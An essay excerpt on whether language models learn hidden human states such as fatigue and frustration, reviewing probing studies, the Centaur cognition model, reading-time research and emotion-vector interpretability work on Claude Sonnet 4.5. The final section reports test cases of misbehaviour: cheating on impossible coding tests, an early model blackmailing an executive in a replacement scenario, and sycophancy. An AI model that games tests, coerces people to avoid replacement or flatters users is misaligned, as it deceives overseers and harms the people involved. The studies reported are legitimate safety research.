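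Part of this test may have been impossible. Newton's formula needs a planet's mass, but the planet's positions reveal almost nothing about it, because a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same orbit around a sun. The mass is like tiredness that leaves no trace in the text. This can't explain the whole failure, though, because the network still did badly when the researchers rescaled the forces for the planets of our own solar system to remove the masses.

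### The inductive bias probe

A network might predict forces badly and still have organised what it learned around Newton's variables. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to test for this kind of organisation more generally. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned to represent the world by certain states, it should easily learn new tasks that depend only on those states.

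The test is easiest to follow for the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. They did this 100 times, with new labels each time, and looked at how each copy labelled other sequences. One score measures whether sequences that lead to the same position get the same label, and another measures whether those that lead to different positions tend to get different labels. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means the copies' labels carry no information about the position.

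A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. Training made the other four types of network in the study more consistent in their guesses for the same position. On a version of the test for orbits, the network often made similar guesses for orbits in very different states.

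The Othello networks were more likely to confuse two positions if both allowed the same next moves. A language model with this tendency would group writers by what they are likely to type next, and might group exhausted writers with hurried ones.

In the belief-state experiments, a small network distinguished hidden states that gave the same prediction for the next symbol. This seems to conflict with the inductive bias probe's results because the two tests measure different things. An ordinary probe shows whether a network's activity contains information about a state, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the network relies on that state when it learns something new. Researchers could apply the inductive bias probe to fatigue by training a model on a few texts labelled with something that depends on tiredness, such as the writer's reaction time, and checking how well it generalises.

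Strange Loop Canon uses the orbit experiment as evidence that models learn patterns rather than what generates them. A note to the essay rightly adds that the experiment shows only that this network did not learn the law, not that it was unable to represent it.

### Three changes that recover the force

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a transformer to represent the force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they traced the earlier failure to how the network received its data, and changed three things.

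The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Two neighbouring positions could have different tokens, and before training these were as unrelated as any other pair. The network had to learn which tokens were close together, and did so only roughly. Inside the network, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, so Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers.

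Using numbers created another problem. When the network predicted many steps in a row, small errors built up, and planets flew off or fell into the sun. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

Shortening the network's memory had the largest effect on how well its activity encoded the force. When the memory was cut from 100 past positions to only the last two, the R² for the force rose from about 0.9 to 0.999, while the R² for the shape of the ellipse fell from about 0.998 to about 0.9.

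It is easy to see why two positions would lead to the force. If nothing pulled on a planet, it would continue in a straight line, and over short steps the force supplies the correction:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only the last two positions must compute the acceleration to predict well, but a network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

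This experiment was simpler than the original. There was one planet, and the sun's pull was the same in every system, so the network never had to infer a mass. The researchers also read out the force with linear probes but did not test whether the network used it. Still, a few general changes to the set-up fixed much of the failure, which shows that it was not inevitable.

This result is less encouraging for fatigue. The network with the longer memory made better predictions but represented the force less well, so a developer choosing between the two by their loss would have picked the one that learned the ellipse. The researchers also knew beforehand, from Newton's law, that a memory of two positions was enough. Nobody has a similar law for tired writing, and a short memory would make fatigue harder to learn because two words reveal almost nothing about a writer's state.

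The difference between fitting a curve and calculating a force matters most when something interferes. If a passing star nudged a planet, a network that had fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions would keep predicting the old orbit for a while, while one that calculated the force would be right again within two steps. Similarly, a language model might classify a document as one with many typos and predict well until the writer takes a nap halfway through and starts making fewer.

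### Text that describes interventions

People also write about what happened when they changed something, whereas the argument so far has treated text only as observations. For example, a sleep laboratory publishes the results of keeping volunteers awake, a manager explains that the reports improved after the deadline moved, and a student mentions that the essay made more sense after a nap.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that data can come from interventions even if the learner only reads about them, just as the results in a scientific paper don't become observational because we read the paper instead of writing it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific text is full of claims about interventions, and cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at identifying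 which of two things causes the other.

In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert who investigated systems of five variables by changing each variable in turn. One particular variable never affected another in the training systems, but it did in the test systems. The network discovered this effect by experimenting and used it to get close to the best possible score.

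Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of fatigue and haste. The rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. The researchers also trained the networks to predict short explanations. Networks whose explanations mentioned shape later chose objects by shape, and likewise for texture. A writer who adds "sorry, no sleep" to a page of mistakes gives a similar explanation.

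Under this reply, training still rewards only word probabilities, but a wider range of text counts. Stories A and B predict the same frequency of typos and short sentences, but they predict different reports from an editor who spent a month correcting typos as they appeared. If the training text includes that report, a model that relied on the wrong story would have a higher loss.

The reply is limited because the networks in these experiments could intervene and observe the results, whereas a model reading a tired person's email can't test how the email would change if the person had rested. Lampinen and colleagues also say that confounded data remain a difficulty for passive learners.

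A more basic problem is that a model could learn the editor's report without connecting it to tired writing. Predicting a sentence in a sleep journal and predicting a typo in an email are separate tasks, and different parts of a network could handle them. Training rewards the connection only where both appear together, for instance in a diary whose author writes badly, sleeps and then continues, because the remark about sleep helps predict the later typos.

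### Knowing that sleep helps and using it

There is good evidence that models often fail to use what they know about people. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested models on short stories about characters with limited knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. When the researchers reminded the model of the mental state, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%.

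The reminder shows that much of the failure came from the models not applying what they knew. The size of this problem depends on the model and the task, since all three models were fairly small and the gap between identifying a mental state and applying that knowledge almost disappeared on another of the study's tests.

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for interventions. They tested models on 30 social science experiments in two ways. In one, the model predicted whether a change, such as a penalty, would raise or lower some outcome. In the other, copies of the model played the participants with and without the change, and the researchers compared the results. The best model scored 0.847 for predicting the direction of the effects and 0.453 for reproducing them.

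Zheng and colleagues also prove that a model can estimate people's states correctly and still get their behaviour wrong. In their example, a change raises the chance that people believe cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4. People cooperate only when they believe this, so their cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The model has the same beliefs but always cooperates, so its cooperation rate stays the same. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to write clean prose might correctly infer that a character is exhausted but still write the character's diary without any slips.

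These tests mostly used questions or role-play. A more relevant question for tired writing is whether a hidden state can change the probabilities a model gives to words, and there is some evidence that it can. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) measured these probabilities in 41 models, using stories in which a character either did or did not know that an object had moved. The character's knowledge shifted the models' predictions about where the character would look. The best models gave a higher probability to the correct place 74.5% of the time, compared with about 82.7% for people.

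In those stories, the text shows what the character could know, but a model usually has to infer a writer's tiredness. Base models may also be biased towards competence. Kang and colleagues report that they reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. Such a model might predict too few slips from an exhausted writer even if it correctly identified the exhaustion.

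Vafa and colleagues found a comparable problem in physics. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few of the forces on it, without saying the numbers were forces. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law, but most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones might recognise the pattern.

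None of these experiments is about fatigue, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a base model a page with several typos, add a note, and measure the probability the model assigns to further typos. The right answers are easy to calculate for the toy writer. After 6 typos in 200 words, the chance that the next word is a typo is about 1.7%. That should fall to 1% if the note says the writer has now had a full night's sleep, but stay at 1.7% if it says only that the deadline has moved, because haste doesn't affect the toy writer's typos.

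Proofreading provides another way to check whether a model has learned the hidden cause. After 200 words without a typo, the chance that the next word is a typo is about 1.03%, because the writer is probably rested. If a note is added that a proofreader corrected those 200 words, the lack of typos is no longer evidence that the writer is rested, and the chance of a typo in new, uncorrected text should return to 1.2%.

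A model could get the sleep note right merely because people who mention sleeping well tend to write carefully. To rule this out, researchers could interrupt tired people halfway through a document and let a random half of them nap, so that the writers don't choose for themselves whether to rest. They could then compare the actual change in typos with the change the model predicts.

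## Whether models reproduce human limits or only human answers

Fatigue limits what a person can do. A doctor at the end of a night shift may want to write a thorough note and still forget a symptom. A language model continuing that note has every earlier word available, so if it omits the symptom, it is presumably predicting that this writer would omit it.

Nobody has measured the effects of fatigue on prose very precisely, but psychologists know a lot about other human limits, such as how many digits people can repeat back and how quickly they can press a key. Researchers can use these to test whether a model trained on human behaviour acquires limits like ours or only learns the answers that people with those limits tend to give.

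### A model trained on ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and which keys they pressed. They trained the model to predict the choices of 90% of the people and tested it on the other 10%.

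For people in the test group, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists build for a single task. These losses use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments unlike those in its training data, including a gambling task with three options and a set of logic problems.

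Centaur's probabilities also help predict how long people take to answer. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which response to make. Binz and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to predict nearly 4 million human response times. Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation, Llama's 75% and the specialised models' 77%. These percentages also cover variation that the statistical analysis fitted separately, probably including each person's usual speed, so the differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves.

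Centaur can indicate when a person would hesitate, but *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of Centaur's own responses take the same time, while people's do not.

### Digit lists and reaction times

The sharpest criticism of Centaur is that it lacks the most basic human limits. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that it therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways when given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, Bowers and colleagues could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. These figures come from *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (Kritik Bakış, 2025), a repost of a *Science* news report.

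The memory result is striking because Centaur had trained on this task. According to the model's preprint, *Centaur* (2024), the training data included 97,012 key presses by 472 people who tried to repeat lists of digits. In a sample session, one person gets lists of three, four and five digits right and then makes mistakes with six. After training on many such failures, Centaur predicted people's key presses better than Llama did, typically assigning a probability of about 58% to the key the person pressed, compared with 52% for Llama.

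The specialised model for this task scored only 39%, but it was essentially a table of how often people press each key when a given key is correct. It ignored the length of the list, so it could not predict more mistakes with ten digits than with three. The same kind of table served as the specialised model for several other tests of memory and attention. Centaur's wins on these tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether it has learned a human memory limit.

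A defender of Centaur could reply that the memory test was unfair. People in the original experiment saw a series of digits and then had to recall them, but the transcript still shows the digits while the model predicts the key presses. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has given people the text version of these experiments. A patient person who could look back at the list would also get 256 digits right.

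This explains how Centaur can recall so many digits, but its prediction is still wrong. Centaur is meant to predict what people did in the original experiment, and its training data included their mistakes on lists that appeared in full in the model's input. Anyone who had watched hundreds of people struggle with seven or eight digits would expect them to fail at 256. Centaur seems to have learned the mistakes people make on lists of ordinary length without learning the limit that causes them, much as the orbit network in the previous section learned the planets' paths without learning the force. Measuring how its error rate changes between seven digits and 256 would help, because a model could be accurate within the range of its training data and wrong only beyond it.

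The reaction-time result is weaker evidence. Centaur doesn't physically press a key, so a response time of one millisecond is presumably a number in the text. If the instructions describe a participant who answers that quickly, such a number is a somewhat reasonable continuation. A good model of people should still give it almost no probability, because no instruction can make a person press a key in a millisecond.

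According to the preprint, Centaur operates in nearly real time because simulating one session of a gambling task takes about 30 minutes, compared with about 20 for a person. Orr and colleagues reject this reasoning because Centaur's speed depends on the hardware. A faster computer would shorten the simulated session, but we would learn nothing about people from the change.

Their broader objection is that Centaur's design does not rule out any pattern of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn this pattern if it were in the data. If someone trained it on transcripts in which people made fewer mistakes the longer they stayed awake, it would probably learn that too. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts artificial players. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted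 64% of human responses and 35% of an artificial agent's. But Centaur was trained on human data, so this result does not show that it would be unable to learn nonhuman patterns from other data.

### Predicting the next choice and making all of them

A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still behave very differently from them when it acts alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game in which one of two options pays out more often, until they swap without warning. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, because people mostly do. But if the model plays the game itself, it keeps choosing the same option even after the swap.

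The same problem arises with fatigue. Suppose a writer's typo rate rises by 0.2 percentage points per page, from 1% on the first page to 2.8% on the tenth. A model that expects each page to have the same rate as the page before will be wrong by only 0.2 points each time, because it sees the writer's actual typos on each page before predicting the next. But if that model writes ten pages by itself, starting at 1%, its typo rate will stay around 1%. The model can follow the rise in a tiring person's typo rate without being able to reproduce it.

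Namazova and colleagues compared the two abilities on three tasks. The first was the game with the swap, in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20% until they changed places after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when each model played alone, Llama adapted to the swap more like the learner did. Centaur never switched in some of its 32 games and seemed to choose at random in others. This task compared the models with a standard formula for learning from rewards, not with real people.

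The second task did use human data. People choose between two slot machines, either once or six times. When they have six choices, they are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model did. When Centaur played the game itself, it did not respond to the number of choices the way people do, and its choices improved less over the game than theirs.

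In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did. Like the 256 digits, these errors do not reproduce a human limit, because a model that makes too many mistakes also imitates people poorly.

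Binz and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion when they tested Centaur on the slot-machine task by feeding its own choices back into it. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things, since players can earn the same average while distributing their good choices very differently over a game. But the groups also disagree about Centaur's exploration, and settling that would require a shared measure.

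### What Centaur relies on

If Centaur understands the tasks, changing the instructions should change its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had done best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.
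- They deleted everything except the person's key presses.

With either no instructions or the misleading order, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. It did worse in every altered version than in the original, so it does use some of the text that Liu and Ding removed. An earlier study, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had found that Centaur kept its lead when the instructions lacked crucial information, but Liu and Ding thought Centaur might have inferred the task from the remaining instructions.

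They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, but two of their three tests seem to be weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. In one, the instructions say always to answer J, but the person in the transcript keeps pressing other keys, so a good predictor should predict that they will continue to ignore the order. The other removes the instructions but still mentions trees, gardens and points, from which a reader could guess the task.

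The version with only key presses is more revealing because it gives Centaur no task to understand. People repeat themselves, alternate between options and fall into habits, and Centaur can apparently learn a lot from these patterns. The *Centaur* preprint contains similar evidence from two experiments, in which Centaur predicted people's answers better than should be possible if each answer were independent of the person's earlier ones. When it had to predict each answer without seeing the others, it only matched the specialised models.

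Much of Centaur's advantage seems to come from a person's earlier responses, which would also contain the evidence of tiredness. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that a model could track fatigue. According to the preprint, good predictions require inferring something about the person behind the responses. But a habit of pressing the same key is much easier to detect than tiredness, and Centaur could use it without estimating the person's state.

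Other language models can also fit human choices well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other models information about the structure of a two-step gambling game but did not train them on it. These models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If models with such different training fit people about equally well, we can't tell from the fit which of them, if any, chooses the way people do.

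### A larger collection and its effect sizes

Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Tests on it show that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, as discussed in the first section, but also that base models are getting better at it. The comparison is clearest in the Qwen family, where Binz and colleagues found that each new generation of base models predicted people better than the last.

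Post-training did the most harm on tasks involving language or reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This training would presumably also overwrite the slips that tired people make, since rewarding accurate answers discourages careless ones.

The study reports its results as Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

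d = (average loss of one model − average loss of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the losses

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels can be misleading here because some human responses are easy to predict and others nearly impossible, which makes the standard deviation large and d small. In the original Centaur study, the improvement over Llama had a d of only 0.20, but the typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. The post-training effects from the first section, 0.11 and 0.14, are somewhat smaller but not trivial, while an effect of 0.02 is close to nothing.

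In this larger test, Centaur improved the fit to human behaviour by an average of 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.48. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that Centaur can't generalise beyond its training data. It doesn't show whether Centaur reproduces human limits, because most of these tasks ask people to choose between a few options within a normal range of difficulty, and a model could predict all of them well and still recall 256 digits.

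### Whether the data contain fatigue

None of the tasks listed for Psych-101 or Psych-201 tests how performance declines over a session. The closest are a task about how much mental effort people choose to make, a study of stress and patience, and one of how happy people feel from moment to moment while gambling. None of these measures sleepiness or time spent working.

The data may still contain the effects of fatigue, since each transcript covers a person's whole session in order and so includes any decline in their answers towards the end. Most sessions are probably too short to cause much fatigue, though. The average person in Psych-201 gave about 125 responses, which might take ten minutes or an hour depending on the task.

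One of the longer tasks is the N-back test, which has 20 blocks. People see a stream of letters and press a key to show whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the preprint's sample session, the person responds to some of the first eight letters in the fifth block and none of the remaining 13, then starts responding again in the next block. They may have been tired, bored or interrupted.

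Centaur was trained to predict which key a person pressed, but not whether the person pressed one at all. Its training scored only the text of the responses, and Psych-201 uses the same kind of scoring. This leaves out some of the most useful evidence, because missed signals are one of the clearest signs of fatigue in laboratory tests of alertness.

A similar problem may explain why Centaur's loss in the preprint was suspiciously low, zero to four decimal places, on a task that tests whether people can stop themselves from pressing a key. The loss was probably calculated only on key presses, with only one key available. If so, a model could get a perfect score without predicting when people fail to hold back.

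Researchers could test for fatigue with the data they already have. They could also score missed responses, compare how often people lapse early and late in a session, and check whether a model predicts the difference. They would need to hold task difficulty constant, because the N-back test gets easier after a bad block and harder after a good one. They should also run the models without a person's responses as input, since a model given someone's recent lapses could predict more of them without having learned that lapses become more common as a session goes on.

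### Why a better predictor can be a worse reader

Language models also have advantages that even wide-awake people lack. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that these advantages make the models increasingly poor stand-ins for human readers.

Evidence on this question comes from reading times. People read a word faster when they can predict it, so researchers can compare the probability a model gives each word with how long readers spend on it. In earlier studies, the models that predicted text best also matched reading times best. Among the more powerful models studied from around 2022, those that predicted text better matched reading times worse. Many words were much more predictable to these models than to people.

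Oh and Linzen give two reasons. The first is that models train on far more text than people read and forget far less of it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", such a model will probably predict "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. Consistent with this explanation, models underestimated reading times more for names than for other words, and the problem was worse for larger models.

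The second reason is that transformers have near-perfect access to every earlier word in their context, even one from thousands of words ago. When a passage appears twice in the same text, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People read the passage faster the second time, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word.

Models also differ from people in how they handle grammar. In "The keys on the table is rusty", the verb should agree with "keys", but people often accept the sentence because "table" is closer to the verb. Models make this mistake much less often. Sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, slow people down far more than the models' probabilities predict. Models may be able to keep several readings open at once, while people commit to one and then have to start again.

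Most of this evidence is correlational, and Oh and Linzen call for experiments that directly vary readers' knowledge and the demands on their memory. Studies that weaken the models do support the explanation. Models trained on less text fit reading times better, as do some models that give extra weight to recent words or receive only a few of them. In these cases, researchers got closer to human behaviour by building in a limit that better prediction alone had not produced.

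Newer base models predict people better in Psych-201, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests use the models differently. In the reading studies, researchers use a model's difficulty with a word to estimate the reader's difficulty, so a model with more knowledge than the reader will do badly. In Psych-201, the model predicts what a person will do, and more knowledge than that person has can help, just as a teacher who knows the right answer can still predict which wrong answer a pupil will give.

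For tired writing, the difference matters most when the model writes alone. A tired person may repeat a point because they have forgotten making it, but the model still has the first version in its context. It can write the repetition only by predicting that this writer would repeat themselves, so it must have learned how often people forget and after how long. A model with a human-like memory would sometimes repeat itself without having learned anything about forgetting.

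Models have limits, but these can be very unlike ours. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* describes a study that gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. As the lists grew longer, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. Such a decline can look like fatigue, but people's accuracy stayed stable. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

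### Asking a model to imitate a tired person

The simplest way to get a model to imitate a tired person might be to tell it that the person is tired. Binz and colleagues tested this general approach in Psych-201, though not for tiredness. Before each transcript, they put a short interview in which the participant gave details such as their age, gender, nationality and education. Where possible, it also included clinical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires. They then measured whether the interview helped the model predict that person's responses.

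It barely did, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 depending on the model. Base models did no better than instruction-tuned ones. The result was the same when the analysis included only experiments on how behaviour changes as children grow up, where age is known to matter.

Descriptions can change what a model writes. In an experiment described earlier, attributing answers to a careful "Professor Smith" made them more accurate. But it is easier to change a model's output than to make it fit a particular person. The transcripts may also have made the interviews redundant, since someone's first fifty answers probably predict the next one better than their nationality does.

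A note that someone has been awake for twenty hours might be more useful than a note about their age, because it describes a temporary state that could affect every answer. But it might be less useful, because people respond so differently to lost sleep. The Psych-201 result is a reason not to assume that such a note would help, though it still might.

People can easily see human weariness in a model. In December 2023, some users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and a few suggested that it had learned from human writing to do less work before the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch tested this "winter break" idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two different dates. In a post on X, Lynch reported that responses averaged 4,298 characters when the prompt said it was May and 4,086 when it said December, with 477 responses for each date. The difference of about 5% was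 highly statistically significant, but it was not significant when the researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result.

Even a reliable difference would have been weak evidence for the idea. Lynch used a single task, and the test did not show that people write shorter programs in December. If they do, a model could match the pattern by learning that December dates tend to come before shorter text, without estimating how tired anyone was.

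A better test would start with writing by people who were actually tired, which none of these studies used. Researchers could ask people to write about similar topics after a normal night's sleep and after a night without any. They could then give a model each person's rested text, ask it to write the tired version, and compare its changes with those in the person's own writing. A model might reproduce obvious signs, such as mentions of yawning and complaints about coffee, but miss subtler ones, such as simpler sentences or a higher rate of uncorrected typos.

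The comparison would also need a version in which the model imitates the same person after a good night's sleep. Without it, researchers could mistake the model's ordinary style for fatigue, as happened with the model-written clinical notes that scored as more fatigued than doctors' own. The text should be several pages long, because in a short email a model could simply add a fixed number of mistakes. In a longer text, researchers could check whether the model makes more mistakes as the night goes on, and whether it repeats a point from the first page at about the time a tired person would have forgotten making it.

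## Whether predicting frustration involves anything like being frustrated

A model that imitated tired people perfectly might still contain nothing that works like human tiredness. The same is true of frustration, which AI assistants seem to show much more often than tiredness. The best-known argument that a model can predict such states without being in them is an analogy between the model and an actress.

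### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to know them as individuals, so playing a typical drunk isn't enough. Learning this would not make her drunk, nor would acting out her predictions if someone then asked her to.

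Now suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network. An adjustment that made her drunk would also make her thinking sloppy, so she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, and whoever was adjusting her brain would learn not to make her drunk.

Four assumptions support the conclusion:

1. Predicting many different people is a different task from being one of them.
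2. Being in the state would make the predictions worse.
3. Training gets rid of whatever makes predictions worse.
4. A language model can't predict people by using itself as a template.

The last assumption answers the objection that people often predict someone's anger by getting slightly angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because all human brains share the same basic structure. A network starts out nothing like the people it has to predict, so becoming angry would not make prediction easier for it.

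The argument accepts that a model can track a person's state, just as the actress must know how drunk each person is, but it denies that tracking a state puts the model in that state. It concerns models that learn only to predict text, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that no machine could have anything like a human mental state. They say that anyone who thinks further training makes the inner actress resemble her character needs an additional argument.

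The second assumption is very plausible for drunkenness and fatigue, which impair thinking in general. A network that became careless whenever it read a tired writer's text would also get worse at predicting names, grammar and topic. The assumption is less plausible for frustration, which makes people give up sooner, take shortcuts and blame others. Much of this is a change in what they choose to do rather than in how well they can think. A network could contain a state that changed a character's choices in the same way without making its predictions worse. The argument is therefore weaker evidence against something like frustration than against something like fatigue, and finding out whether a model has something like frustration requires examining its internal workings.

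### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told it to convey the emotion without using the word or its synonyms.

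The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should have become apparent. They calculated a vector for each emotion, meaning a direction in the network's activity:

emotion vector = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity in stories about all the emotions

They also removed the directions along which the model's activity varied most on emotionally neutral text. The further the model's activity on a new text points along the "afraid" vector, the more strongly that text activates its representation of fear.

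Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors varied most along a dimension that corresponded to valence (pleasantness), and another major dimension corresponded to arousal (energy). People had rated 45 of the 171 emotions in an earlier study, and the vectors' positions on these dimensions correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by it, and expected much simpler methods to find a similar structure. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested a method that gives each word a single fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and represents a story as the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. On a similar set of stories, which also avoided naming the emotion, this method identified the right one of 12 emotions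 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Stories about grief share a lot of vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. So a researcher can read an emotion from a model's activity even if the model has done little more than associate words.

Word associations don't easily explain another test. The researchers gave Claude messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activity increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector. In a second version, the user felt great, said the pain had gone and asked for help getting more. Early layers of the network responded similarly to 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The digit 8 isn't frightening by itself, so the model must have combined the number with what it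 had learned about the drug.

The Tylenol test also shows that the vectors don't simply represent the writer's mood. This writer is cheerful, so a model estimating only the writer's feelings should not have represented terror. The vector seems to represent the emotion that fits the situation, or the reply the model is about to write.

### The same vectors in other models

Other researchers have found similar vectors in models not trained to be assistants. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. The correlations with human ratings were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. This supports the idea that predicting text is enough to teach a model to represent emotions.

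Arousal, the dimension closest to fatigue, is again weaker than valence. Hollowell does not count it as replicated, because it appeared as a separate dimension only in later layers and only with the full list of emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models and found correlations of up to 0.83 for valence and up to 0.45 for arousal. The best arousal correlation fell to about 0.2 when a different model had written the stories.

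Hollowell's results suggest why. In the base model, the vectors for single tokens, before any processing of context, gave a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence but only 0.18 with ratings of arousal. Individual words reveal more about whether a feeling is pleasant than about how much energy someone has, so a model has to work out arousal from context. The same is probably true of tiredness.

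### From representing an emotion to acting on it

Claude could represent all 171 emotions without any of them affecting its own choices. To test whether the vectors influence Claude's own preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

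The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with an alternative would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

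These are answers to hypothetical questions, so tests of what the model does are more informative. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes coding tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. Activity along the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, Claude cheated more often when the "desperate" vector was added and less often when the "calm" vector was added.

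In another test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios, although the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of the anger vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

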